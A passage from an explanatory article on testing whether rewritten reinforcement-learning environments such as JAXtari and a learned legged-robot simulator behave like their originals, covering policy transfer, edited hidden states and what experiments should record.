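The paper's own numbers are less clear. HalfCheetah policies trained in the rewrite averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the original. That 107-point difference exceeds the 100-point margin, so the published averages don't support a pass. In the Pokémon simulator, every policy won equally often in both versions, but policies trained in the original won 31 percent of their battles and those trained in the rewrite won 41 percent. The two versions evidently behave the same for a given policy. However, the paper defines the gap it tests for as the difference in quality from training in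 one version rather than the other, and by that definition a gap of about 9 percentage points remains.

As the developers of JAXtari point out, a trained policy can also fail because of a trivial difference, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that a rewrite has an important error. But transfer can reveal errors that scores within a single version don't show. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) studies a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Policies trained entirely inside three rebuilt versions of this network scored between 3.8 and 5.1 points there, compared with 2.1 for a policy from the released version. When the researchers ran all four policies in a physics simulator, the one from the released version fell in 10 percent of episodes, and the other three fell in every episode.

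In the same audit, policies from the two most damaged versions stood still and ignored every command, so they never fell. They had the third and fourth best scores of nine in the physics simulator. The researchers noticed this because they also measured whether the robot walked.

### Why agreement in normal play doesn't cover edited states

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger policy may reach states that their tests never visited. Better training helps the tests cover those states, but not states that no policy can reach.

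Suppose a programmer rewrites the nine-cell corridor, where the green tile is always in cell 9, and makes one mistake. The original ends the episode with a reward when the agent reaches the tile, but the rewrite does so when the agent reaches cell 9. While the tile stays there, the two behave identically for any sequence of steps. Replays match exactly, learning curves agree, algorithms rank in the same order and policies transfer perfectly, because all of these tests stay within the nine reachable states. If an experimenter then moves the tile to cell 1, an agent that has learned to walk to the tile goes there and earns nothing in the rewrite, and the experimenter may conclude that it has learned the wrong goal.

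Amidar could cause the same problem in a real study. A rewrite might replace the enemies' apparent lookup table with a rule based on their positions. If that rule produced the same loops, the two games would look identical until someone moved an enemy.

A direct way to check a rewrite against the original is to make the same edit in both and compare the next few steps. HackAtari makes this possible for many Atari edits. In Pong, for example, an experimenter could hold the enemy's paddle still in both HackAtari and JAXtari and see whether the ball bounces off it in the same way. Other edits, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, have no original to compare with, so the rewrite's behaviour afterwards is whatever its programmers decided. Component tests help in both cases, because a programmer can call a single function, such as collision detection, on any state.

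### What to record

The Farama Foundation asks researchers who use ALE to report the repeat probability and the set of actions available to the agent. A study that edits hidden state needs to record more. For an experiment with the lazy enemy in Pong, a sufficient record would include:

- The environment's full name, such as ALE/Pong-v5, and the release numbers of the packages and the emulator. For a robot task, this includes the release of the physics engine.
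- The frame skip, repeat probability, action set, observation format, any changes to the reward, and what ends an episode, even where these are defaults, since defaults change.
- The learning library and its release, all its settings, the number of training frames and every random seed.
- Which policy the researchers tested (the last one or the best one seen in training), and its score in every episode, with and without the edit.
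- The edit itself, as code: which variable it changes, to what value, at which steps, and how often it failed.
- For a rewritten game, which equivalence tests the researchers ran, and whether these included the edited states.

It also helps to publish a few complete saved states from just before and just after the edit, along with the actions and states that followed. Another researcher can then load the saved states, repeat the actions and see at which step, if any, the two simulators diverge.
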